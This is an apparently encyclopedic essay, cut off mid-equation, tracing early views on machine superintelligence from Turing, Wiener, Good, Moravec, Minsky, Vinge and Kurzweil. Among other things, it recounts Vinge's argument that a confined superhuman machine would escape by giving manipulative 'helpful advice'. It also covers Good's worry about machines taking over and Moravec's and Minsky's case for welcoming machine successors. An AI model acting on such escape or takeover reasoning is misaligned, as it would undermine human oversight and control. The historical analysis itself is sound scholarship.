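# Early expert views on machine superintelligence: Kurzweil, Brooks and other researchers, and how they changed

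## What the first warnings said, 1950 to 1970

Machine superintelligence is a hypothetical machine mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) need only be able to do the full range of human intellectual work. Some authors set a higher standard for AGI than others, so two forecasts of it may concern quite different machines. An intelligence explosion is one proposed route from AGI to superintelligence, in which machines design better machines, which then design better ones again. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use the phrase more loosely, for any chain of events by which human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems far beyond humanity as a whole.

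Since 1950 a small number of researchers have argued in public about whether people will build a superintelligent machine, how soon and how suddenly it would come, and whether the result would be good for people. An answer to one of these questions settles little about the others. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, expected fast progress and a good outcome. The roboticist Rodney Brooks expected slow progress and thought most of the alarm misplaced. The mathematician Norbert Wiener described a danger that does not depend on superintelligence.

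### Turing on machines taking control

In 1950, Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the theoretical groundwork for the computer, proposed what people now call the Turing test in his paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. In the test, a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. He expected that in about fifty years a computer would do so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes of questions.

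A year later, Turing discussed the consequences in two radio talks that made different predictions. Turing (1951), in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC lecture broadcast on 15 May, mainly defended the view that one could reasonably describe a digital computer as a brain. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks reprinted its best-known lines in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019). In them, Turing reasoned that a machine able to think might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" He allowed that people might keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", but said the species would still "feel greatly humbled". The harm he describes here is mostly to human pride, and he assumes that the machines can be switched off.

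Turing (1951) went further in the other talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, which he gave on *The '51 Society*, a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester in which a panel debated each week's guest. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes the talk's two key claims in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early writing on the subject. Once machine thinking had started, Turing said, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He inferred both claims from his account of how computers might learn and improve. He referred his listeners to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, in which a people has outlawed machinery for fear that the machines would supplant them. In that passage he gave neither a date nor a remedy, and he did not explain why machines that outthink people would also want to rule them, or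 would come to rule them without wanting to.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's refutation

Norbert Wiener gave a different kind of reason. He was a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. On 27 December 1959 he lectured to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago, and its journal *Science* printed a version on 6 May 1960. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) began by disputing the popular assumption that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course.

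Wiener's case against that assumption starts with speed. People may be able, in principle, to understand anything a machine does, but still not understand it in time. A driver who sees a wall too late will hit it, however good the brakes. He pointed out that this problem arises even when the machine is no more intelligent than its operator, as long as it is faster.

Learning makes the difficulty worse. Wiener's example was a program that played checkers. The simplest kind gives fixed weights to factors such as the value and mobility of the pieces, uses them to score each possible move, and picks the move with the highest score. A learning program also stops occasionally to work out which weights would have best fit the games it won, then plays on with those. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours, such a program could beat the person who had written it. By then, the programmer no longer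 had a useful understanding of why it chose one move over another.

Wiener warned that a machine might fulfil the purpose it was given without doing what people wanted. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner may go bankrupt on a stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. His graver example was a machine that decides when to launch missiles. Its designers would have to train it on war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably have wiped out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener compared these dangers to folk tales of literal-minded magic, among them W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation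 for his son's death. He concluded that anyone who starts a process too fast to interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

In this argument, the danger comes from combining speed with a badly stated purpose. A slow machine with a badly stated purpose is only a nuisance, because somebody will notice the problem and correct it. Speed is useful when the purpose is exactly right. The argument is an early statement of what researchers now call the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend.

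Wiener also worried about machines that do not obey, which fits less easily with his warnings about machines that do as they are told. He wrote that people want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He thought the dominance of machines that Butler had foreseen would come nearer as machines worked at higher levels. But he also thought that, for a long time, there would always be some level at which the brain was better than the machine. He did not propose halting research. He asked scientists to imagine where full use of their inventions might lead, and rejected the assumption that faster is always better.

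Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* on 16 September 1960. By his own account of the experiments, the program needed 8 to 10 hours of machine play to learn to outplay him, starting from the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of factors whose proper weights nobody had specified. So the two men did not disagree about what the program could do. In the refutation's central passage, abridged in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", has no will and, barring malfunctions, puts out only what people have put in. Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's, either "as specified in advance" or subsidiary ones that follow from those under the programmer's rules. Samuel wrote that to think otherwise is to believe either in magic or that human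 will is an illusion.

Samuel's objection has force against Wiener's slave comparison, because talk of machines dominating their masters implies that they have a will, and Wiener had not shown where they would get one. It does not apply to the bottle factory, where the machine has no will and ruins the owner by carrying out his intention exactly as he specified it in advance. The two men also meant different things by "put in". Samuel had put in the learning procedure, and in that sense everything the program did came from him. But Wiener was talking about the final weights, which Samuel had not put in. Samuel comes close to conceding Wiener's point when he mentions subsidiary intentions, because a goal that a machine derives by rule from a stated goal may be one that the programmer never considered.

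Neither Samuel nor Wiener changed his position much. The abstract of Samuel (1962), *Artificial Intelligence*, describes the field as "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In his late book *God & Golem, Inc.*, quoted in The Marginalian (2019), Wiener warned readers not to expect "a comfortable hammock" where they would be waited on by robot slaves. Samuel was still disputing Wiener's views nearly two decades later, in comments he drafted for the mathematician P. R. Masani. Samuel (1981) contrasted a "level-headed" Wiener of 1952, who had seen no great harm in computers, with the later man and his "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He thought the fears had proved largely unjustified, but admitted that Wiener's calm in 1952 had rested on a belief that computers would stay far inferior to the brain in size and complexity, and that the new integrated circuits were closing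 that gap.

Samuel's contrast is too sharp. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, which has little sympathy for Wiener, describes an essay he drafted for the *New York Times* in 1949. The essay already uses the story of the monkey's paw and warns that machines will do what people ask of them and "not what we ought to ask them to do". His worry about badly chosen purposes therefore came before the calm of 1952 and outlasted it. By 1960 Wiener had added evidence, from Samuel's own program, that a machine could get beyond its author's understanding.

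The exchange reached newspapers, and one ran IBM's side under a headline saying that electronic brains were no threat to man's world. In October 1964, *Fortune* magazine put the question to business readers in *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), which opened with the same sorcerer's apprentice that Wiener had used.

### Good's intelligence explosion

Irving John Good, usually known as I. J. Good, proposed a mechanism for the growth of machine intelligence, which Wiener had left vague. Good was a British statistician who had worked under Turing on German ciphers at Bletchley Park during the war. According to the IEEE Computer Society's profile *Irving John (Jack) Good*, he also advised IBM for a few weeks in 1958 and 1959, partly to assess the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network. He first set out his ideas on ultraintelligence in talks in October 1962 and January 1963.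 flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces his note that he finished a first draft in April 1963 and amended it slightly in May 1964.

The paper appeared in the series *Advances in Computers*. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued in these steps:

1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
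2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could do the same in turn. There would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make, on condition that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

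The third step is hard to reject once one accepts the definition. People built the first machine, and it is a better designer than they are, so it can improve on what they built. The fourth step, an explosion, requires more than each generation being better than the last. If every generation added half the improvement of the one before, the machines would improve forever, but the total gain would never exceed twice the first improvement. For an explosion, the improvements must stay large and the time between generations must stay short. Good skips both requirements when he writes "unquestionably", and much of the later disagreement about suddenness is about whether they would be met.

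Good also distinguished between a machine as clever as a person and one far cleverer. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had remarked that there was no need to build a machine with a man's intelligence, since people can already make human brains by having children. Good accepted the economic argument but drew the opposite conclusion. He thought that if engineers could build such a machine at all, it was "fairly probable" that they could build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost, though the doubling was a guess. He also thought that the designers would first have to understand much more about the brain or human thought, and most of the paper is a theory of how networks of neurons might store meaning and memory. The section on ultraintelligent machines and their value takes up about four of the paper's more than fifty pages.

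He wrote that it was more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. This estimate fitted his view of computer hardware. The IEEE Computer Society's profile of him quotes his 1962 speculation that computers would reach ten billion pulses a second by 1978, and that a million units running at that speed might be enough to model the cerebral cortex.

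Good is more hopeful about the outcome in the paper than its reputation as a warning suggests. Its first sentence is "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker who went looking for Good's papers after his death, connects the sentence with the nuclear arms race and other dangers of the time. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book *Our Final Invention*, Barrat also quotes a 1962 chapter in which Good expected the machines to give useful political and economic advice. Good added that they would need to do so to make up for problems they had caused, such as unemployment from cheap robots and overpopulation from the end of disease.

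The condition about docility is the cautious part, and people who quote the paper often leave it off. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* ends the sentence at "need ever make", which makes a conditional claim unconditional. The condition is also odd, because people would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, which would already have to be docile and truthful to tell them. In the paper's famous paragraph, Good does not explain where that first docility would come from. Wiener had at least identified what people would need to get right beforehand.

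### Forecasts from the founders of the field

Good, a statistician from outside artificial intelligence, stated his predicted date as a probability. Two of the field's founders made bolder forecasts, or were reported to have made them, within a few years of his paper.

Herbert Simon, an American social scientist, had helped write one of the first programs to prove theorems in logic. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) he predicted that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". No such machines existed by 1985. Simon's bar is roughly AGI, perhaps higher, since "any work" includes manual jobs. It also includes designing computers, so anyone who accepted both Simon's date and Good's reasoning should have expected the feedback loop to begin by 1985. Simon himself forecast only the work that machines would do. *Will AI Succeed?* quotes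 him in 1995 as holding that computers had by then been thinking for 35 years, "in smaller or bigger ways". If the standard for thinking is that generous, a program that does one intellectual job well can seem close to one that does them all.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field's optimistic claims in the mid-1960s, and Seymour Papert of MIT answered him in 1968 with *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. In a chapter headed "Liars?", Papert considers whether Simon had hidden unexpected difficulties, and another heading is "Norbert Wiener Exaggerates".

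The forecast with the shortest timeline in this period is attributed to Marvin Minsky, who helped found MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory. On 20 November 1970, *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being". The machine would then educate itself at great speed, reach the level of genius within months, and have powers beyond calculation a few months later. This forecast described the same kind of intelligence explosion as Good's but added a timetable, which ran out in 1978. Minsky maintained that Darrach had misquoted him, so the article is only weak evidence of what Minsky believed, though it does show what a mass-market magazine was willing to print about AI in 1970. Simon's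 forecast is better evidence of his own views because he published it under his own name.

The *Life* quotation implies a date between 1973 and 1978, and Simon predicted 1985. Good allowed until the end of the century, but for a machine well beyond either of theirs. He was also the only one of the three who attached a condition about control.

### Good's reversal in 1998

Good, who lived until 2009, later reconsidered. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography as part of his acceptance. He wrote it playfully, in the third person. In the text Barrat prints, Good recalls the opening sentence of his paper, explains that he wrote it during the Cold War, and says he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He adds that international competition makes it impossible for people to prevent the machines from taking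 over, and that he "thinks we are lemmings".

Barrat's book is the only source for this wording. Nobody read the biography aloud at the ceremony. Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend for some thirty years, kept a copy and gave it to Barrat, who published the passage with cuts. The IEEE Computer Society's two profiles of Good confirm the award and its year, but neither contains the passage. Barrat was not a neutral reader, since he shared the view he had found, and he gets small facts wrong. He puts Good's birth in 1915 and his wartime work in Hut 18, while the society has 1916 and Hut 8. But he says he held the document himself, and before Pendleton found it, she had told him that Good had changed his mind. The quotation is probably sound, though the original would be better evidence.

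Good changed his mind about whether the result would be good for people, but he did not withdraw the feedback loop, so "reversal" overstates the change. He also stated his new view mildly, with the verb "suspects", though he had once written "unquestionably". His reason had little to do with engineering. In 1965 he thought the outcome depended on whether the first machine would be docile. By 1998 he thought that rivalry between countries would keep people from stopping the machines.

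## Machines as humanity's successors: Moravec, Minsky and Vinge

In the 1980s and 1990s, a few researchers largely assumed that machines would overtake people, and asked whether people should mind. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought of the machines as humanity's descendants and welcomed them. Marvin Minsky welcomed them too. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, expected nearly the same event but was much less comfortable with it.

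Moravec also tried to calculate how much computing a brain does, and then when an ordinary buyer could afford that much. Good had only speculated about how many fast processors it would take to model a cortex.

### From the retina to the brain

In the early 1970s Moravec was a student of John McCarthy, one of AI's founders, and was trying to make a computer see in three dimensions. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that the laboratory's mainframe was far too slow even for that. McCarthy thought that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, joking that these would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec decided that the field needed faster computers.

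He made the case in two books, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), and in a paper between them. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it well, and robot vision programs do a similar job, so it offers a rate of exchange between nerve tissue and computing. He measured computing in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. The sum goes like this:

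1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each reports on edges or movement in its own patch of the image, roughly ten times a second. That makes 10 million detections a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Matching the brain therefore takes 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second.

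Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS applies to efficient programs that do the same work as clumps of about a thousand neurons. Simulating the brain cell by cell would need more. Divided among 100 billion neurons, 100 million MIPS gives each one 1,000 instructions a second, which Moravec accepted was probably too few to simulate a real neuron.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power in two ways. The first used Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It did the chess work of a general-purpose machine running at 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would explain why the two were about equal. But he gave no independent reason for choosing a thirtieth over a third or a thousandth, so the check is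 close to circular. The second check compared memory with speed. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, which is also a guess, the brain holds one megabyte for every MIPS, the same ratio that computer buyers tend to settle on.

The third step is the weakest, because it assumes that brain tissue does no more computing per unit of volume than the retina does. In *Mind Children* Moravec had scaled up by the number of neurons and reached only 10 trillion instructions a second. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. With the neuron counts in his 1998 paper, the older method would give just 1 trillion, so the choice between neuron count and volume can alone change the result a hundredfold. Other scientists thought that even his highest figure was far too low. In IEEE Spectrum's special report *The Singularity* (2008),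 the neurobiologist Steven Rose suspected that the brain also computes at scales above and below the neuron, through hormones and genes among other things, and that its total power might be many orders of magnitude greater than the enthusiasts believed.

Computing power grows by doubling, so the delay such an error causes depends on how many doublings it takes to make up. Moravec reported a doubling every one to two years in the decades since the war. At those rates, if his figure were 100 times too low, the hardware would be delayed by fewer than seven doublings, or 7 to 13 years. An error of ten orders of magnitude would take 33 doublings to make up, or 33 to 66 years.

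Moravec used the history of AI to address a separate doubt, whether intelligence would follow once the hardware was powerful enough. Between 1960 and 1990, the computers that AI researchers used became vastly cheaper but stayed at about 1 MIPS, which on his scale is barely the power of an insect. After 1990, the power available to a single AI program doubled every year and reached 500 MIPS by 1998. In those years programs began to read print, recognise speech and drive cars across the country. He concluded that a lack of computing power had held the field back for thirty years, so its slow progress was little guide to the future.

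This fits the record he describes, though the 1990s also brought better methods, especially programs that learn from examples. Moravec answered that learning only starts to beat hand-written rules on fast machines. The psychologist Steven Pinker, also writing in IEEE Spectrum, thought that processing power alone would not solve the field's problems. Moravec wrote that it would count against his view if computers someday had enough power to match a whole brain and still could not reproduce some animal or human skill. Scientists would then, he wrote, have to look for an ability that brains have and computers lack.

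### How Moravec's dates moved

Moravec first tried to estimate the brain's power by comparing its switching operations with those in computer circuits. He based his later forecasts on the retina. The table shows how much computing power he thought was necessary and when he expected each kind of machine to provide it.

| Forecast | Instructions per second | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
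| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked microprocessors, from a project on the scale of the Apollo programme | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer, given the effort that went into weapons laboratories | About 2000 |
| *Mind Children*, 1988 | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 paper and *Robot* | 100 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer | By about 2030 |
| 2008 article | 100 trillion | A typical personal computer | 2028 to 2038 |

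The first two dates depended on somebody paying for a crash programme, and nobody did. From the mid-1980s Moravec based his predictions on the falling price of ordinary computers. He argued in 1998 that even where supercomputers were powerful enough, no owner would tie up a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of real people were available for less. In his view, humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000.

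After that change, Moravec's hardware date hardly moved, although his target did. Between *Mind Children* and *Robot*, he raised his requirement to ten times the computing at a tenth of the price. But computers had been getting cheaper faster than he had expected, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. In his own essay for IEEE Spectrum, Vinge gave Moravec's 1988 prediction as 2010, twenty years before the later end of Moravec's range. The 2010 date was probably for supercomputers rather than desktop computers, since Moravec wrote in 1998 that supercomputers would be more than powerful enough within a decade.

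The 2050 date comes from Moravec's *Scientific American* article *Rise of the Robots* (2008). Its subtitle gives 2050 as the year by which robot brains will start to rival human intelligence. In the text, Moravec was bolder, expecting a freely moving machine with a person's intellectual capabilities by 2040 and robots that surpass people "well before 2050". He thought personal computers, then at about 10,000 MIPS, would close the ten-thousandfold gap with the human brain in 20 or 30 years. That implies a doubling every 18 to 27 months, slower than the yearly doubling he had reported for the 1990s.

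Moravec's date of 2030 is for affordable hardware, and 2050 is for a robot that can do everything a person can. Both dates were already in the 1998 paper, so the second is not really a postponement of the first. In that paper, Moravec compared human skills to a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. Arithmetic and rote memory were lowlands already under water, and chess and theorem-proving were the foothills. Locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were the peaks, which he expected the flood to cover within another half century, or by about 2048.

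Robots would match simpler animals before they matched people. By 2010, in the magazine's version, a robot with 20,000 MIPS and the mind of a lizard would do simple chores. A mouselike second generation would learn from reward and punishment, a monkeylike third would rehearse its actions in a simulated world, and a fourth would reason as people do. Moravec (1994) had drawn the same parallel in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, where he expected machines with reptile-like senses and movement after a thousandfold rise in computer power that decade.

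### Why Moravec and Minsky welcomed successors

Moravec was sure that the fourth generation would outperform people at everything, physical or intellectual. Whole companies would run without human employees or investors. People would still play a central part in writing the laws governing those companies, and would otherwise live like "today's comfortable retirees". The robot scientists, whom he called "our artificial progeny", would make most of the discoveries.

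Moravec was blunter with the writer Charles Platt, who reported in *Superhumanism* Moravec's view that robots would be as smart as people by 2040 and would then displace them as the dominant form of life on Earth. Moravec told him that the human form "clearly isn't designed to be a scientist". He said that people need years of unnatural training to do the work, and that their brains begin to deteriorate just as they start figuring things out.

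Minsky (1994) also began with the limits of the body. His *Scientific American* essay *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* pointed out that centuries of better medicine had lengthened the average life but not the maximum, which is about 115 years. He thought the mind had limits too. Based on memory experiments, he estimated that people can store no more than about two bits of lasting information a second. At that rate, someone who learned for twelve hours a day over a hundred years would store about three billion bits, less than a compact disc held.

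Minsky's remedy was to replace parts of the body and brain one at a time. Surgeons already replaced some failing organs, and he expected that once researchers understood what a region of the brain did, they would find ways to extend it and eventually to substitute for it. He argued that a substitute need only reproduce the original part's effects on its neighbours, because each part of a brain has evolved to be insensitive to most of the detail inside the others. People would eventually have made themselves into machines, perhaps able to think a million times faster, so that half a minute would seem as long as a year. Minsky therefore saw little sense in talking about "us" and "them". He thought that robots would inherit the Earth, "but they will be our children", and he preferred Moravec's phrase for them, "mind-children".

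Minsky had long assumed that machines would surpass human intelligence. *The Mind of the Machine* quotes an earlier remark of his that it is unreasonable to expect them to become nearly as intelligent as people "and then stop". He left open whether people could keep control of them, "assuming that we would want to".

Minsky combines two different futures in his case for succession and does not remark on the shift between them. In one, a living person changes by degrees and is still there at the end, so "us" and "them" may well merge. In the other, engineers build new minds from scratch, and the existing people grow old and die, or lose their place. The two groups stay separate in that future, and calling the new minds children does not change what happens to everyone else.

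The moral objection is to the second future. Even if machines are certain to surpass people, that is no reason to welcome it. Parents expect their children to outlive them, but not to take over the world while the parents are still in good health. Most people would have no say in whether this happened. The successors might also care about nothing that people value, and their intelligence would do little to make up for that.

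In Platt's summary, Moravec replied that the robots would love us, and that another few thousand years of "the same old human soap opera" might not be worth wanting anyway. His magazine article gives something like a reason for the first claim. Owners would train household robots with rewards and penalties, and a third-generation robot asked why it had put candles on the table might answer that its owner likes candlelit dinners and that it likes to please its owner. This is plausible for a household servant but harder to believe of companies with no people in them. For those Moravec relied on human laws, but a machine better than people at everything would also be better at finding its way round a law. The soap opera remark does not answer the objection, because a person can find human history tedious and still not want to lose a place in it.

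Minsky replied with an argument about values. He thought that traditional ethics concentrates too much on individuals, and should also weigh larger things such as cultures and the sciences. Human minds, he argued, exist because of all the creatures that lived and died in the course of evolution, and people owe it to them to see that the effort does not end in "meaningless waste". On this view, what matters is that minds and knowledge continue, whichever species carries them. Much then depends on what the successors are like, but Minsky mostly asked questions about this, such as what mind-children should know, how many of them people should make, and who should decide their attributes. He admitted that no popular ethical system had proved able to deal with such choices. When he tried out his ideas on several audiences, at least three quarters of the people seemed to feel that human lives were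 already too long. He found it worrying that so many were resigned to die, but their response might equally have shown that few people wanted what he was offering.

Two other researchers accepted the forecast and said that it frightened them. Hugo de Garis, who worked in Japan on evolving electronic "brains", argued in *The Artilect War* (2005) that humanity would split over whether to build godlike machines, which he called artilects. He expected a war between the Cosmists, who would want to build them, and the Terrans, who would want to stop them, and he thought it would kill billions. Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, warned in *March of the Machines* (1997) that machines more intelligent than people would come to dominate them by the middle of the century. Even so, de Garis kept trying to build artificial brains, and Warwick had surgeons implant electronics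 in his arm because he thought that people might keep up by becoming part machine.

### Vinge's singularity

Vinge had no such eagerness to defend. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, opened by announcing that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence. "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." He saw four ways in which it might happen:

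- Engineers build a computer that is awake and more intelligent than people.
- A large computer network, together with its users, wakes up as a superhuman entity.
- The link between people and computers becomes so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists improve the human brain directly.

The first three depend largely on hardware, and Vinge, citing Moravec, relied on the steady trend in computing. Platt had teased him that AI enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He expected machine minds to appear only after hardware was well past the level of the human brain, because the software would probably take many false starts.

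Vinge called the event a singularity because existing models of the future would stop working there. He argued by comparison with evolution. Animals adapt mostly at the speed of natural selection, which tries things out in the world. People can solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can try things out in their heads. A mind that ran such trials much faster again would be as far beyond people as people are beyond animals. It would also create even more intelligent minds, on an even shorter timescale. This last step is Good's intelligence explosion, but Vinge thought Good had not faced its consequences. He wrote that a machine of that kind would not be humanity's tool, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees".

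Eric Drexler, an early advocate of nanotechnology, had proposed confining superhuman machines, physically or by rules, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge argued against physical confinement by asking the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Five of the prisoner's years would last less than three minutes for the masters. Within a few years, Vinge wrote, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also lead to freedom. He called a mind that is merely faster than a human one "weak superhumanity", and distinguished it from a mind of a better kind. He thought a dog's mind running at enormous speed for a thousand years would probably not arrive at a single human insight.

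The argument shows how hard it would be to confine the machine while also taking its advice, but Vinge only assumed that the machine would want to escape, as a human prisoner does. Its masters could also refuse any advice they did not fully understand, but then they would lose most of the benefit of having it.

He made a similar point about rules built into a machine, like the laws that Isaac Asimov gave the robots in his stories. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and competition between people would favour the more dangerous version. Vinge thought governments could not stop this either, even if all of them were terrified. In his view, each advance brought such a large military and economic advantage that a country which banned it would only ensure that somebody else got there first. I. J. Good reached much the same conclusion five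 years later. Of all the parts of Vinge's case, this argument about competition relies least on guesses about what a superhuman mind would be like, but he asserted it more than he argued for it.

Vinge thought human extinction was possible, and perhaps not the most frightening outcome. The new minds might keep human-level ones for narrow jobs, much as people keep animals. He also acknowledged that none of this might happen. If single neurons turned out to be far more powerful than most people believed, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate its increasingly complex design.

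He most wanted to encourage the third route, which he called intelligence amplification. He thought it would be much easier than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a person. It also lets people take part in the change. His suggestions included chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, better tools for groups working together, and connections between nerves and electronics. He noted that the internet was advancing faster than anything else on the list and might bring on the singularity first.

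Vinge had hoped his paper would show that amplifying human intelligence was a safer approach, but he admitted that it had not. One of his readers pointed out that amplification could create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge suggested that because humans evolved through millions of years of deadly competition, a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced human one.

The best outcome Vinge could imagine was that people would become their own successors, which is close to Minsky's hope. But Vinge was less sure that anyone would survive the process in a sense that mattered. He argued that a mind that lives indefinitely has to grow, and asked of one that has grown enough, "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?" Minsky's gradual replacement doesn't solve this problem, because even if every step preserves the person, the being at the end may have little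 in common with the one at the start.

### Vinge's signs, and what he later revised

Fifteen years later, Vinge wrote an essay called "Signs of the Singularity" for the IEEE Spectrum report. He stood by his date of 2030, barring a catastrophe. He also added a fifth route, called Digital Gaia, in which the tiny processors embedded in everyday objects together amount to a superhuman being.

One sign to watch was whether computer hardware kept improving, which depended on whether programmers could keep finding profitable uses for it. Another was the shrinking range of work that only people can do. Vinge borrowed an image from the economist Robin Hanson, much like Moravec's flood, in which a continent of human-only tasks had become scattered islands by the end of the 1900s, and the question was whether any island was safe. He conceded that if the singularity came through computer networks, the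 signs might be ambiguous and people might argue about whether it had already happened.

In a talk summarised by the Long Now Foundation (2007), Vinge imagined a future without a singularity, in which large automation projects fail catastrophically, hardware development then lags, and no strong AI appears. Such events would suggest his forecast was failing, which makes his position easier to test than most, at least for hardware.

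Vinge was less definite about how fast the change would happen. In a passage of the 2008 essay that Gizmodo reproduced, researchers finally get one experiment right and the result transforms the world "in just a matter of hours". He took such a sudden change seriously because malicious software had already spread quickly across the internet, and because early humans could change their surroundings far faster than other animals. The spread of malicious software shows how quickly a finished program can copy itself, but not how quickly a program can become more intelligent. His view had changed little since 1993, when he guessed at a runaway "perhaps in the blink of an eye".

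Vinge did not move the dates either. Boing Boing's *Vernor Vinge predicts singularity by 2030* (2009) quoted him as saying again that he would be surprised if the singularity had not happened by 2030. When friends asked whether the world was on schedule, he answered in *The Technological Singularity* (2010) that it was. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), he said that the singularity was "not at all a sure thing" but was the most likely future that avoided catastrophe. He told Reason magazine that it might never happen, and that nuclear war between states was the most likely existential threat.

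In those 2010 notes for a talk, he replaced the rise of humankind as his preferred precedent with the Cambrian explosion, the relatively sudden appearance of many complex animals about half a billion years ago, because several routes might succeed together and produce many kinds of mind. He still distrusted a sudden jump in human intelligence, since people are "naturally bloody-minded", but thought that a gradual one could go better. He also gave a new reason for the new minds to keep ordinary people around. Disasters can happen even to superhuman machines, and a species that can survive without advanced technology would make a good "all-purpose backup". The argument depends on the machines' interests, not their affection, though it would justify keeping only enough people to start again.

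Vinge died in March 2024, six years before the end of the window he had predicted. In *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Orban (2024) republished a 2008 interview and wrote that the challenge the two of them had discussed was still open and "more urgent than ever".

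## Ray Kurzweil: accelerating technology and merger with machines

Vinge hoped that people might become their own successors, but doubted that much of them would survive the change. Ray Kurzweil welcomes the same outcome and predicts when it will happen. He is an inventor who had started four companies by the end of the 1990s. Their products included reading machines for the blind, music synthesizers and speech recognition software. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil recalls meeting Marvin Minsky in 1964, while still in high school, and studying with him at MIT from the following year.

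Kurzweil has developed his argument over four books since 1990. It starts from the price of computing, which falls at a compounding rate, so he expects machines to reach human level by 2029. He expects people to start connecting their brains to machines in the 2030s, and he thinks that by 2045 the part of the mind they were born with will be a tiny fraction of the whole.

### The law of accelerating returns

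Kurzweil calls the compounding the law of accelerating returns. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) explains it with two feedback loops. Engineers use each generation of computers to design the next, so better computers lead to quicker improvement. As computing gets cheaper, people also spend more on it, which speeds up improvement further. He believed that any evolutionary process accelerates in the same way, including the evolution of life, where the first cells took billions of years and later steps took far less time.

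Kurzweil wrote that most forecasters miss this acceleration because they assume progress will continue at the rate they are used to. When scientists began sequencing the human genome, critics calculated from the speed of the machines at the time that the job would take thousands of years. The scientists had allowed fifteen years and finished slightly early.

An appendix to *The Singularity is Near* (2005), headed *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), expresses the first loop in two equations. V is the computing power that a unit of money buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and c₁ and c₂ are constants:

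V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

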